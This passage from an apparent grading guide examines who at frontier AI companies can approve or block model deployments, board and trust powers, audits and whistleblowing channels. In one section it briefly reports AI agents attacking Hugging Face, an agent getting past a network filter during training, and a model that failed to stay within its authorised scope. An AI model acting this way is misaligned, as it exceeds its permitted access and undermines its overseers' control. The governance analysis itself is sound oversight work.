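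The table will need checking whenever the policy changes. Anthropic (2026) publishes marked-up copies of most new versions, so this is fairly quick. The changes recorded for versions 3.3 and 3.4 concern thresholds, redactions and the scope of reports, and do not change the joint determination. A comment on who decides under version 3.2, which the Future of Life Institute's July evidence covers, therefore still applies.

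### The other four companies

The same method gives a shorter table for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In the last column, "no" means that executives can go ahead despite an objection, or that there is no procedure for objecting. "Unclear" means that someone approves the launch, but the company has not established who that is or whether the chief executive could overrule them.

| Company and framework | Who decides on deployment | Can a named safety officer or body refuse? |
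|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | CEO and RSO together | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | No |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | An "appropriate governance function" | Unclear |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Chief AI Officer | Unclear |
| xAI, August 2025 framework | No procedure linking thresholds to deployment | No |

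OpenAI is the easiest to score. Its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the evidence on a model and makes a recommendation, which leadership can reject. Leadership can also act without the group's advice, and this weakens the SAG more than it may seem to. An advisory committee can have real influence if executives must wait for its advice and explain in writing why they reject it, because few people want to have signed that explanation if an accident follows. If executives can skip the committee, there may be no advice for them to reject, and so nothing they have to explain.

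Emergencies are a decent argument for letting leaders act alone, but only to stop or restrict a model. If a released model turns out to be helping someone make a weapon, nobody should have to wait for a committee to meet before switching it off. A company could let any senior executive pause a deployment immediately while requiring the committee's advice before a launch or a restart. A grader who finds an emergency clause should check whether it also lets executives launch or restart a model without that advice.

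OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, so a grader should find the latest version before using the "no" above and check whether it makes the SAG's approval a condition of deployment. If it does, the answer changes, even if nothing else about the group does. A bigger committee that meets more often and writes longer reports would still have no blocking power if it could only make recommendations.

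Google DeepMind's "appropriate governance function" could be a committee, a senior manager, or the executive who most wants to launch. Somebody has to choose which function is appropriate, and an outsider can't tell whether they choose before or after learning how each candidate would vote. The Future of Life Institute recommends that the company establish clear decision-making authority and appoint an executive risk officer. The wording may be vague because large companies reorganise often, and a policy that names a committee becomes outdated when that committee is replaced. The company could solve this by listing the current body, its chair and its powers in an appendix, which it could update without changing the rest of the framework.

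Meta's Chief AI Officer both runs the risk process and approves deployment, so it is clear who is responsible for a bad launch. This improves on Meta's older text, which referred to an unnamed "leadership team". But the officer who must judge the safety work also managed it, and an unfavourable judgment would reflect on his own department. If his approval is a strict condition, he might be able to refuse a launch that Meta's chief executive wanted. Even so, it would be strange to call this an independent safety check, since he also answers for the models' success. The grader should give Meta full credit for naming a decision-maker and assess blocking power separately.

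For xAI, the Future of Life Institute found no procedure that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment. A company in this position can measure a dangerous capability, record the result accurately, and release the model without anyone having made a decision under the framework. No safety officer can refuse the release, because nobody has to seek an officer's approval. Stelling and colleagues note that a draft of xAI's framework included specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyber capabilities. The final framework, published the following month, omitted those thresholds. This was not a breach, because the draft wasn't binding, but it is unclear who at xAI, if anyone, had to review the cyber results and approve the release.

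### What SaferAI's scores measure

SaferAI's criteria for decision-making and for advice and challenge cover much the same ground as the decision-rights table, but using its scores in place of the table can mislead a reader who wants to know who can block a model. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their go/no-go rules, which set out how a company decides whether to proceed with a model. Yet Stelling and colleagues also conclude that it is not clear who has final decision or veto rights.

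Both findings can be true because a framework that scores 50% can still have important gaps, such as failing to identify who decides. Suppose Tarn's framework contained only this: "We will release a model above our biological threshold only if its safeguards block 99% of test attacks. A launch review will examine the results at least ten days before release." It includes a condition, a test, a deadline and a meeting, but no named decision-maker. If the safeguards blocked 97% of attacks and somebody at the review argued that the two-point shortfall didn't matter, a reader could not tell who would settle the question.

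Stelling and colleagues also warn that their criteria test whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is good. This limit is reasonable for a study that compares hundreds of passages. A high go/no-go score is still a good sign, because a launch with written conditions is easier to question than one without them. A grader can use the score to check that rules exist, then use the decision-rights table to find out who applies them.

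The scores for an executive risk officer need similar care. Anthropic received 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), while G42, Cohere and Microsoft received 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Stelling and colleagues describe Anthropic's post as similar to an executive risk officer, but the RSO helps to make decisions that a conventional risk officer would only challenge. The 75% is evidence that Anthropic described the job well in the older version of its framework that they graded, but not that the RSO would prevail in a disagreement with the CEO.

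Cohere came last on governance, though it does better than most on having a risk officer. It discloses who decides and very little else, so an individual score may reveal little about governance as a whole.

Governance totals are even less useful for finding out whether safety staff have a veto. Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. OpenAI came third among all twelve companies, behind Anthropic and G42, even though its leaders can overrule the SAG. Google DeepMind scored about a third as much as OpenAI, though the powers of its own body are only unclear. OpenAI probably deserves its lead over Google DeepMind because it has described more of its governance, but the higher score doesn't show that its safety staff are better able to stop a launch. Meta's 15% is for its earlier Frontier AI Framework, so it doesn't reflect the Chief AI Officer's present role.

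### One accountable executive or an independent officer

This section has so far treated a second person's power to refuse as a good thing. Some people make a serious case for giving one executive the whole decision instead.

A single decision-maker cannot shift responsibility to someone else. When two people sign, each can be a little less careful because the other has checked, and after an accident the chief executive can point to the safety officer's signature while she explains that she only reviewed the biological tests. A single executive also sees the whole problem and can delay a launch, move forty engineers onto fixing a broken filter, and tell an important customer to wait. A safety officer with a veto may be able to do only the first. An officer whose only job is to prevent disasters may also become too cautious, because she will take much of the blame if a model she approved does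 harm and little of the credit if it helps to cure a disease.

The case for an independent officer is that a chief executive with a launch date to meet may decide that a borderline result is acceptable. An officer who reports to someone else and defines success differently is more likely to notice when it isn't. Stelling and colleagues suggest that a lack of independent oversight may matter more as AI systems become more capable and competition intensifies.

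Requiring a second officer's approval stops fewer unsafe launches if she is not independent of the chief executive. Suppose a company considers 100 unsafe launches and the chief executive, deciding alone, wrongly approves 20 of them. The second officer also misses one unsafe launch in five, but her mistakes are unrelated to his. If both must approve, only 4 of the 100 go ahead. Now suppose she defers to him half the time, perhaps because he decides her bonus. Of his 20 mistakes, she approves 10 by deferring and wrongly approves 2 of the other 10, so 12 unsafe launches go ahead. The written rule is the same in both cases, but her deference cuts the number of launches she stops from 16 to 8.

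In practice, her mistakes and his will be correlated because both rely on the same tests, and if the tests miss a danger, requiring a second signature adds little protection. The officer will also block some safe launches. If she refuses one in ten of them, the delays will hurt the company and the people who would have benefited from the models. Her power to refuse might not be worth those delays for a slightly better chatbot, but it is well worth them for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because the company can still release a wrongly blocked model the following month.

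The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because a company can make one executive accountable for every launch and still give someone else the power to refuse. The executive remains accountable for whatever is released, and the person who can refuse is accountable only for what they block. A shared decision with no rule for resolving disagreement deserves more suspicion, because it can blur responsibility without creating a dependable veto. Anthropic's joint determination carries that risk, although an RSO with enough standing may make it work.

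A grader therefore shouldn't mark a company down for having a single decision-maker when grading who decides. Meta and Cohere do well on that question, and Google DeepMind does badly. A single decision-maker, however conscientious, should get no credit on whether anyone can refuse. To get credit for an independent officer, a company should have to show that the launch can't go ahead without her approval, that the executive she might refuse doesn't control her job or pay, and that she sees the test results in time to act on them.

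## Checking whether a board or trust can stop a deployment

If nobody in management can refuse a launch, the next question is whether anyone above management can. Every company has a board of directors that can overrule the chief executive, and Anthropic also has a trust that elects some of its directors.

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, and Delaware law puts a company's business under the direction of its board. A majority of directors could therefore order the chief executive to cancel a launch, and fire them if they refused. Every board has this power, so it doesn't help a grader distinguish between companies. Companies differ in whether the directors would hear about a problem in time, understand it, and keep their seats after acting on it.

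### Five tests

| Test | What would meet it | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Written power | A rule that lets the body stop or reverse a launch | "Oversees safety"; the general authority of any board |
| Information before release | Test results that arrive while the launch can still wait | A yearly briefing; a report after launch |
| Independence from executives | Members who don't work for the chief executive or profit from the launch | Outside directors with large shareholdings |
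| Staff and expertise | Advisers, a budget and a right to order new tests | One distinguished scientist reading the company's slides |
| Protection from removal | Executives and their allies can't replace a member who objects | A fixed term that the chief executive can cut short |

The five results should not be averaged, because a committee that passes four tests but learns about launches only after they happen can't stop one. Written power and early information are close to strict requirements, while the other three are matters of degree. For example, a committee without staff can still act on a safety test result bad enough for anyone to understand, but it will struggle with a borderline one. A sensible rule is to answer "yes" on blocking power only if a body passes the first two tests, and to print its weaknesses on the other three beside the answer.

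Briefing a board doesn't give it the power to stop a deployment, though companies often describe briefings as a form of control. Suppose Tarn's executives tell the board's safety committee on Tuesday that the pathogen filter failed in 6 of 200 attempts. Two directors object, and the secretary records their objections, but the company releases the model on Thursday. The directors had all the information they needed but couldn't stop the release, because the committee was only entitled to be briefed. The briefing still has some value, since a director who knows about a danger can ask the full board to act and can't claim ignorance afterwards. But graders should give wording such as "will have visibility into" or "will consult" credit only on the second test.

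A power to reverse a release has value, but how much depends on what the company has released. If customers reach the model through Tarn's own servers, the committee can order Tarn to switch it off. If Tarn has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone who downloaded them can run the model and pass it on. A committee that meets on Monday to reverse a Thursday release can then take down only Tarn's copy. So for open weights, only a power to refuse the release beforehand should count. Even with a hosted model, switching it off on Monday doesn't undo the release of harmful instructions it gave someone on Friday.

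The grader should also check which decisions the power covers. A model can do damage during training or while staff use it inside the company, so a committee that controls only releases may be able to act only after the damage is done, even if everyone has followed the rules.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman among its members. Altman left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI announced that executives would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with their concerns.

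The second version of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, divides oversight differently. The SSC can see how the company makes its decisions and can demand reports from its leaders, but the board holds the power to reverse a decision. Altman is a director, so he can take part in any board discussion about reversing his decisions.

A stronger power came out of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a for-profit company, OpenAI Group, because the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change in return for a set of undertakings. Delaware recorded its terms in a statement of no objection and California in a memorandum of understanding. Four of the terms matter here:

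- The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit and reviews safety in the company's development and deployment of models.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, and he can attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive.
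- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission and not what shareholders stand to gain.

The second term lets the SSC block the release of a model it considers dangerous, even if the model passes every threshold in the Preparedness Framework. This written power passes the first test for releases, but whether it does for training and internal use is less clear. The power to require safeguards might cover those, but the undertakings mention halting only releases.

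The SSC does fairly well on access to information, because its chair has the right to attend meetings without an executive's invitation. He still relies on the company's staff to run the tests and describe the results honestly.

The SSC's independence is weaker. When the restructuring took effect, its other three members also sat on the company's board, as did nearly all the nonprofit's directors. The nonprofit also owned about a quarter of the company, a stake worth roughly $130 billion at the time, so its endowment grows when OpenAI's models sell well. The undertakings give partial protection by requiring at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the SSC's chair, to be off the company's board within a year. That deadline fell in October 2026, so a grader can check compliance by comparing the two lists of directors.

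Kolter specializes in the safety and robustness of machine learning, and Paul Nakasone, who was also a member when the restructuring took effect, used to run the US National Security Agency. The four part-time directors have plenty of expertise, but they also need time and people. A grader should look for a budget, staff who report to the committee, and a right to commission outside tests without the chief executive's permission.

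The nonprofit's directors, including Altman, choose who sits on its committees, so they could replace a chair who blocked too many models. OpenAI promised Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance, which might make it harder to do this quietly.

Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the undertakings largely confirmed authority the committee already had. As an example, he said it could request delays until certain safeguards were in place. A request is weaker than an order, but the undertakings are better evidence of what the committee can do, because lawyers negotiated their wording and an interview is informal. Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, so a grader can cite the written power but no public example of its use.

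OpenAI therefore gets a "yes" on blocking power for releases, but the answer for training and internal deployment is unclear. The "yes" is consistent with the "no" OpenAI received for its safety officers and its Safety Advisory Group, because four directors who study the evidence part-time can overrule OpenAI's leaders, while the people who study it most closely can be overruled by them.

### Anthropic's board and trust

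Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This legal form protects directors who give up profit for safety, but it doesn't oblige them to stop any particular launch. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think the form leaves the company wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting society.

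In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic acknowledges that its corporate form lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to supply that accountability. The trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of stock that can't earn them anything but gives them a say in who sits on the board. Under the original design, the trust's share of the seats grew in stages.

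The trustees have no power over deployments as such. When Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, was joining the trust, it described the trustees as appointing directors and advising the board and leadership on critical decisions. Nor can they dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If they wanted to stop a launch that he was determined to make, they would have to work through the board:

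1. The trustees learn of the launch and agree that it is too dangerous.
2. They ask the directors they elected to stop it.
3. If those directors refuse, the trustees remove them and elect others.
4. The new directors win a board vote ordering the chief executive to stop.
5. He obeys, or the board replaces him.

This could work over a few months, but it would be too slow to stop a launch that is days away. The trust is better suited to choosing directors who will act quickly themselves, so whether it can stop a deployment depends a good deal on how many board seats it actually controls.

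#### Counting the votes

In October 2026 Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies file before listing, states that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the Class T directors, who will make up a majority of the board. The seven co-founders together have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that a revised version kept both arrangements, and that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the 50.1%. While all seven remain, any four of them can therefore decide a shareholder vote on those matters.

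The word "generally" may limit the trust's power to choose a majority of the board. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors outright and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. According to a Reuters report in *The Standard*, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee, which Nasdaq allows because it exempts companies controlled by a single body from its usual independence rules.

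If this account is right, the trust can count on only three of the seven votes and needs four to stop a launch. If its three directors vote to stop one and the three elected by shareholders vote to go ahead, the seventh director decides. If she sides with the executives, the trustees can't replace her unless a committee that probably answers to the founders lets them. The seventh director may well be independent-minded, and the founders can't install one without the trust's nomination. The trust can therefore block a candidate it opposes, but it can't force the appointment of one it favors. The article rewrites an Associated Press report and gives the founders 51% where Anthropic gives 50.1%, so the rule on the seventh seat needs checking against the governance section of the prospectus before anyone relies on it.

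The trust had a different weakness before the share sale. It was entitled to a board majority but went about five months without one because a seat was empty. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted four seats for the trust out of seven. The director in one of them resigned in May, and the trustees had still not replaced him on 7 October. That left the three directors they had elected and three others, including the chief executive and his sister. If the vote on a launch had split along those lines, the chief executive could have broken the tie, provided he had no conflict of interest. A grader should count the occupied seats as well as the authorised ones.

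#### The other four tests

The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in the October filing were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Reuters report lists no power for the committee to hold a release. Listed companies usually publish charters for their main committees, so a grader should look for that power in the charter. The board and the trust have an explicit say over a launch only when the argument for it relies heavily on a comparison with competitors. For other launches, the board has only the general authority of any board.

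The trust's formal rights to information are also narrow. Anthropic must notify it before certain actions, and the examples in loops are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Neither covers releasing the next model to customers, which is routine. The trustees may receive safety reports in practice, which would help them, but that practice could end.

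The trust is the most independent body in this section. Its members serve one-year terms, elect their own successors and don't profit from launches. The board is more mixed because its directors include Dario and Daniela Amodei. Financial Express lists about 245 million shares for him and 241 million for her, including certain stock options.

The trustees' expertise is disputed. Anthropic wants trustees who know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bernanke's experience running an independent institution in a crisis would be useful in a confrontation with a chief executive. It wouldn't help him decide whether a biological test was sound, so the trust would need advisers who could judge that.

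#### Who can change the trust

Protection from removal is the hardest test for the LTBT, because trustees can keep their positions but lose their powers. Three documents matter: the certificate of incorporation, which creates the special stock; the trust agreement, which governs the trustees; and a voting agreement, which may restrict how they choose directors. Loops reported in early October that neither agreement was public, and expressed hope that the share sale would lead to their release. A grader should therefore search the prospectus exhibits first.

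Anthropic's own account of its trust describes "failsafe" provisions, included from the start, that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic says it included them because the trust was an experiment and might go wrong. That is a fair reason, since trustees who elect their own successors could become incompetent or eccentric, and somebody should be able to correct them. But the stockholders who hold this power include the people with the most to gain from a launch.

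AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined an older certificate, under which changing the provisions on the trust's stock required a set level of stockholder approval and at least 75% of the board. On a board of seven, 75% means six directors, so any two could have prevented a change. This would have protected the trust well if it had two reliable directors. However, Anthropic amended the certificate in September 2026, and loops expected another amendment just before the share sale, so the older certificate doesn't establish what the current rule is.

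Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. If he is right, neither outside investors nor the founders alone can overrule it. Anthropic will issue employees other than the founders a class of stock that votes only on certain limited matters. Employees might be good judges of a reckless launch because they see the models up close, but many will also own shares whose value depends on the launch. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, so its protection may improve with time.

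*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier critique, raises the possibility that the trust agreement leaves the trustees with no real power, even if nobody intended to sabotage them. The prospectus shows that the trustees do have the power to elect directors, which answers the simplest version of this worry. It doesn't show that they could use that power against executives, founders and staff who all wanted to go ahead with a deployment.

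Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) should be marked "no" for directly stopping a deployment outside the competitor case, with a note that it has substantial influence over who could stop one. Anthropic's board should also be marked "no" for having an express power over ordinary launches. Anthropic could change both answers by giving the safety and risk committee a written power to hold any release for, say, fourteen days unless the full board lifts the hold.

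### Meta and Google DeepMind

Meta's framework doesn't specify the board's role. Its directors presumably hear about large risks, as directors of any listed company should, but Meta hasn't committed to telling them about a dangerous test result before a launch or given them a procedure for stopping the launch. Even if Meta created an excellent safety committee, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, could still replace directors who defy him because he controls a majority of shareholder votes.

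Google DeepMind's framework names no board committee. Its parent company, Alphabet, has a board that oversees risk across the whole group, including search, advertising and self-driving cars. Alphabet's directors could stop a Gemini release, but a grader could credit them with blocking power only if a document required someone to bring them the decision.

An outsider can find a written power, a committee and a list of members at OpenAI, and can trace the trust's influence seat by seat at Anthropic. There is nothing comparable to test at Meta or Google DeepMind, so both fail on written power, and the remaining tests can't be applied without an identifiable body. This doesn't necessarily mean that either company's board is passive.

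### Working SaferAI's oversight score

SaferAI grades this under criterion 4.4, board-level oversight, which has two parts: a board risk committee and another oversight body outside the board. OpenAI does well on the first because of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and Anthropic does well on the second because of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

Take scores of 90% and 0% for OpenAI, and 25% and 75% for Anthropic under version 2.2 of its policy. If the two parts count equally, the results are:

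- OpenAI: (90 + 0) ÷ 2 = 45%
- Anthropic: (25 + 75) ÷ 2 = 50%

Which company ranks higher depends on the weights. If the board committee has weight *w* and the outside body has the rest, OpenAI scores 90*w* and Anthropic scores 25*w* + 75(1 − *w*), or 75 − 50*w*. The scores are equal when 140*w* = 75, or *w* ≈ 0.54. A grader who gives the board committee 60% of the weight would put OpenAI ahead by 54% to 45%. Before quoting the figures above as SaferAI's own, a reader would need to check the weights and scores in the appendices that Stelling and colleagues published.

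Now suppose a body gets 100% if the framework explicitly gives it the power to reverse a launch and 0% if it doesn't. OpenAI's board has that power under the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI gets (100 + 0) ÷ 2, or 50%. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy gave no such power to the board or the trust, so Anthropic gets 0%. This change in scoring alone turns a five-point lead for Anthropic into a fifty-point lead for OpenAI.

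SaferAI had good reason to credit Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A trust that elects directors might keep a board from coming under the chief executive's influence, whereas a committee of directors can't do much once that has happened. Anthropic's arrangement may therefore be better for long-term control of a company. But under the frameworks SaferAI graded, Anthropic's overseers are not better able to stop a model, despite its score of 50% against 45%.

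### What happened when somebody stopped something

A board or trust's written powers are more credible if it has used them against an executive who objected. OpenAI has the most eventful record, and a grader should make the same two entries for each episode.

| Event | Who decided | Does the record show a board or committee blocking a deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of Sam Altman, November 2023 | Four of the six directors | No; they removed the chief executive |
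| Pauses in training, August 2026 | OpenAI, with no individual or body identified | Not shown |
| Wider pause, September 2026 | OpenAI, with no individual or body identified | Not shown |
| Shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI, according to press reports | Not shown |

#### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had full formal power to do so because the nonprofit controlled the company, and most of the directors had no shares in it. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman was reinstated in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

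The directors had a written power and formal independence, but they lost because the staff and the main investor could take the company's value elsewhere. A grader applying the fifth test should therefore ask who could force the directors out without a legal right to remove them, as well as who could vote them out.

Whatever its powers, a board also has to know about a launch beforehand to block it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, told a TED podcast in 2024 that OpenAI's board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

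But this is weak evidence about whether a board can delay a model. The directors dismissed a popular chief executive and gave the staff almost no explanation. Holding one release for three weeks while engineers fixed a filter would have been a much smaller demand on everyone, and might have kept the staff's support. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the new board and, according to OpenAI's summary, concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. The affair showed only that the board could remove its chief executive but couldn't make the removal last.

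#### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, it said its largest planned training run had stayed on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that after an agent in another training run got past a network filter on 20 September, OpenAI stopped that run and announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. At the end of September, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

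These decisions required sacrifices, and they count in OpenAI's favour as evidence of how it responds when something goes wrong. They are much weaker evidence of blocking power. An announcement that "OpenAI" has paused training has at least three possible explanations. The executives may have decided for themselves, the SSC may have ordered them to stop, or they may have stopped because they expected the SSC to order it. In the last case, the committee's power influenced the decision even though the committee didn't use it.

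A pause is weak evidence that the SSC had real power, because executives had their own reasons to stop. Another attack would have damaged the company's reputation and invited lawsuits and regulation. Suppose a pause after such an incident was 90% likely if the SSC had real power and 85% likely if it had none. A grader who started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should raise the probability that the SSC had real power only from 50% to about 51%. The evidence would be far stronger if an executive had wanted to go ahead and been overruled.

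OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and the undertakings explicitly let the SSC halt a release. If the SSC ordered this, it would be the clearest example so far of a board committee at a frontier developer stopping a model. The entry should stay at "not shown" until someone produces evidence of the order, such as a dated committee resolution, a statement from the chair, or testimony from an executive who disagreed. OpenAI could provide some of this evidence without revealing anything dangerous by publishing each year how many releases the SSC reviewed, how many it delayed, and how many of the delayed releases management had wanted to go ahead with.

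## Checking how breaches are found, reported and punished

Tarn's chief executive released a model on Thursday without the written approval that the company's framework required. Suppose an engineer on the release team notices on Friday that the signature is missing. Her discovery matters only if someone hears about it, investigates, tells people who can overrule the chief executive, and makes the company fix the breach. A grader can trace her complaint through the framework to find where it would stop.

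| Stage | Text that earns credit | Gap that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Auditors check the required steps on a schedule | Nobody looks unless an employee complains |
| Report | An anonymous channel with more than one possible recipient | Every report goes to the person accused |
| Investigation | An investigator from outside the accused team, with a deadline | "We will review reports as appropriate" |
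| Escalation | Confirmed breaches go to named directors | The chief executive chooses what the board hears |
| Correction | The company restricts the model until it completes the missing step | A late signature closes the file |
| Disclosure | The company publishes each breach and its remedy by a set date | Publication at the company's discretion |
| Sanction | Named consequences that also apply to executives | "Corrective action" with no examples |

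A strong stage can't make up for a weak one, because each stage handles only the cases that passed the previous one. Suppose somebody notices 60% of Tarn's breaches, staff report half of those, investigators confirm 70% of the reports, and the company penalises someone in half of the confirmed cases. Then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 10% of breaches, lead to a penalty. Hiring better investigators would help less than persuading more staff to report breaches.

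### Audits and compliance reviews

An auditor might have found the missing signature without the engineer's help. SaferAI scores internal and external audit under criterion 4.3, and scores freedom to speak up as part of risk culture, criterion 4.5. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks these marks:

| Company | Internal audit | External audit | Speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 90% |
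| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| G42 | 25% | 90% | 90% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | 75% |
| Amazon | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Magic | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | 0% |

Amazon and Meta are among the seven companies that scored zero for internal audit. Both surely employ internal auditors, as large listed companies do, but their frameworks don't assign those auditors a role. Microsoft scored highest because its general internal audit applies to the framework, though Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether its auditors would examine AI risks and controls or only check the paperwork.

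Checking the paperwork can help find breaches, since it could catch a late signature like Tarn's. G42 promises internal audits of compliance with its policy but scores only 25% for them, because SaferAI also wants auditors to judge whether the controls work. OpenAI's external score of 50% reflects outside checks of its security controls and stress tests of its safeguards, neither of which would reveal that an executive had skipped an approval. G42 and Anthropic have higher external scores because they promise outside reviews of whether they followed their own frameworks.

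In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic committed to a third-party review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could find that a required report was late, that a report never reached the board, or that someone approved a model before the tests were complete. She could not conclude that the tests were too easy or that the company accepted too much risk.

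Timing also limits the review. If breaches happen evenly through the year, the review comes an average of six months after a breach, when the model may already have a successor. The reviewer also needs to apply the version of the policy that was in force when the breach happened. She has less to check under Anthropic's newer versions, because a procedural review can't judge whether an argument for safety is strong enough.

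A grader should first confirm that Anthropic's promise of a review is still in the governance section of its current policy, then look for a completed review. Stelling and colleagues describe the commitment but cite no results. Unless a published report names the reviewer, the period covered, the steps checked and the exceptions found, Anthropic should get credit only for agreeing to a review.

### Where a report goes

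The Future of Life Institute scores whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. It draws on company policies and codes of conduct as well as frameworks, and on what companies disclose in its survey. These are its July 2026 scores for some of the items that matter most to Tarn's engineer:

| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers breaches of the safety framework | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
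| Separate channel for reports about executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Anonymous reporting with two-way contact | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exceptions to confidentiality and non-disparagement terms | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for going public as a last resort | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Acknowledgement within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

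The overall averages don't show these differences. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are within 0.3 points of each other, but Anthropic, unlike the other two, has no dedicated route for employees to accuse the chief executive. Adding one would raise its average by only about 0.25 points, because the item is one of eight in its group and the group is one of five.

#### Anthropic

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy let staff report noncompliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The company also promised to protect them from retaliation and to create a route to one or more directors for reports about the RSO's conduct, which would otherwise go to the RSO.

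Anthropic has since published a separate noncompliance policy. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI insiders who want to raise concerns, notes that staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. The policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished internal policies. An update in February 2026 let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. People often see something odd without knowing whether it breaks a rule, so this should make it easier for them to raise it.

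The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic zero for a channel for reporting executives, while SaferAI gave it 90% for speaking up. The scores probably differ because SaferAI credited a promise to send reports about one officer to the board, and the institute wanted a separate channel for reports about any senior executive. That distinction matters because the CEO and RSO decide on deployments together, so a complaint about the CEO could go to the person who approved the same launch. Anthropic could fix this by sending reports about either of them straight to a director who doesn't work for the company.

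#### OpenAI

In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so only after press reports on its restrictive non-disparagement terms. Its Raising Concerns Policy, updated in January 2026, now gives roles to the board, the legal and compliance department, and the HR department. OpenAI told the institute that it acknowledges reports within seven days and provides updates within 30.

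The policy's weakest point is secure messaging between investigators and anonymous reporters, for which the institute gave OpenAI zero. If Tarn's engineer writes only that "the preview had no sign-off", an investigator will want to ask which model she means and how she knows. OpenAI also scored just 2 for protecting people who report that the company deceived outside evaluators, regulators or the public, or suppressed safety results. This protection matters because a lab's safety staff may be the only people who can tell that a published test result is misleading.

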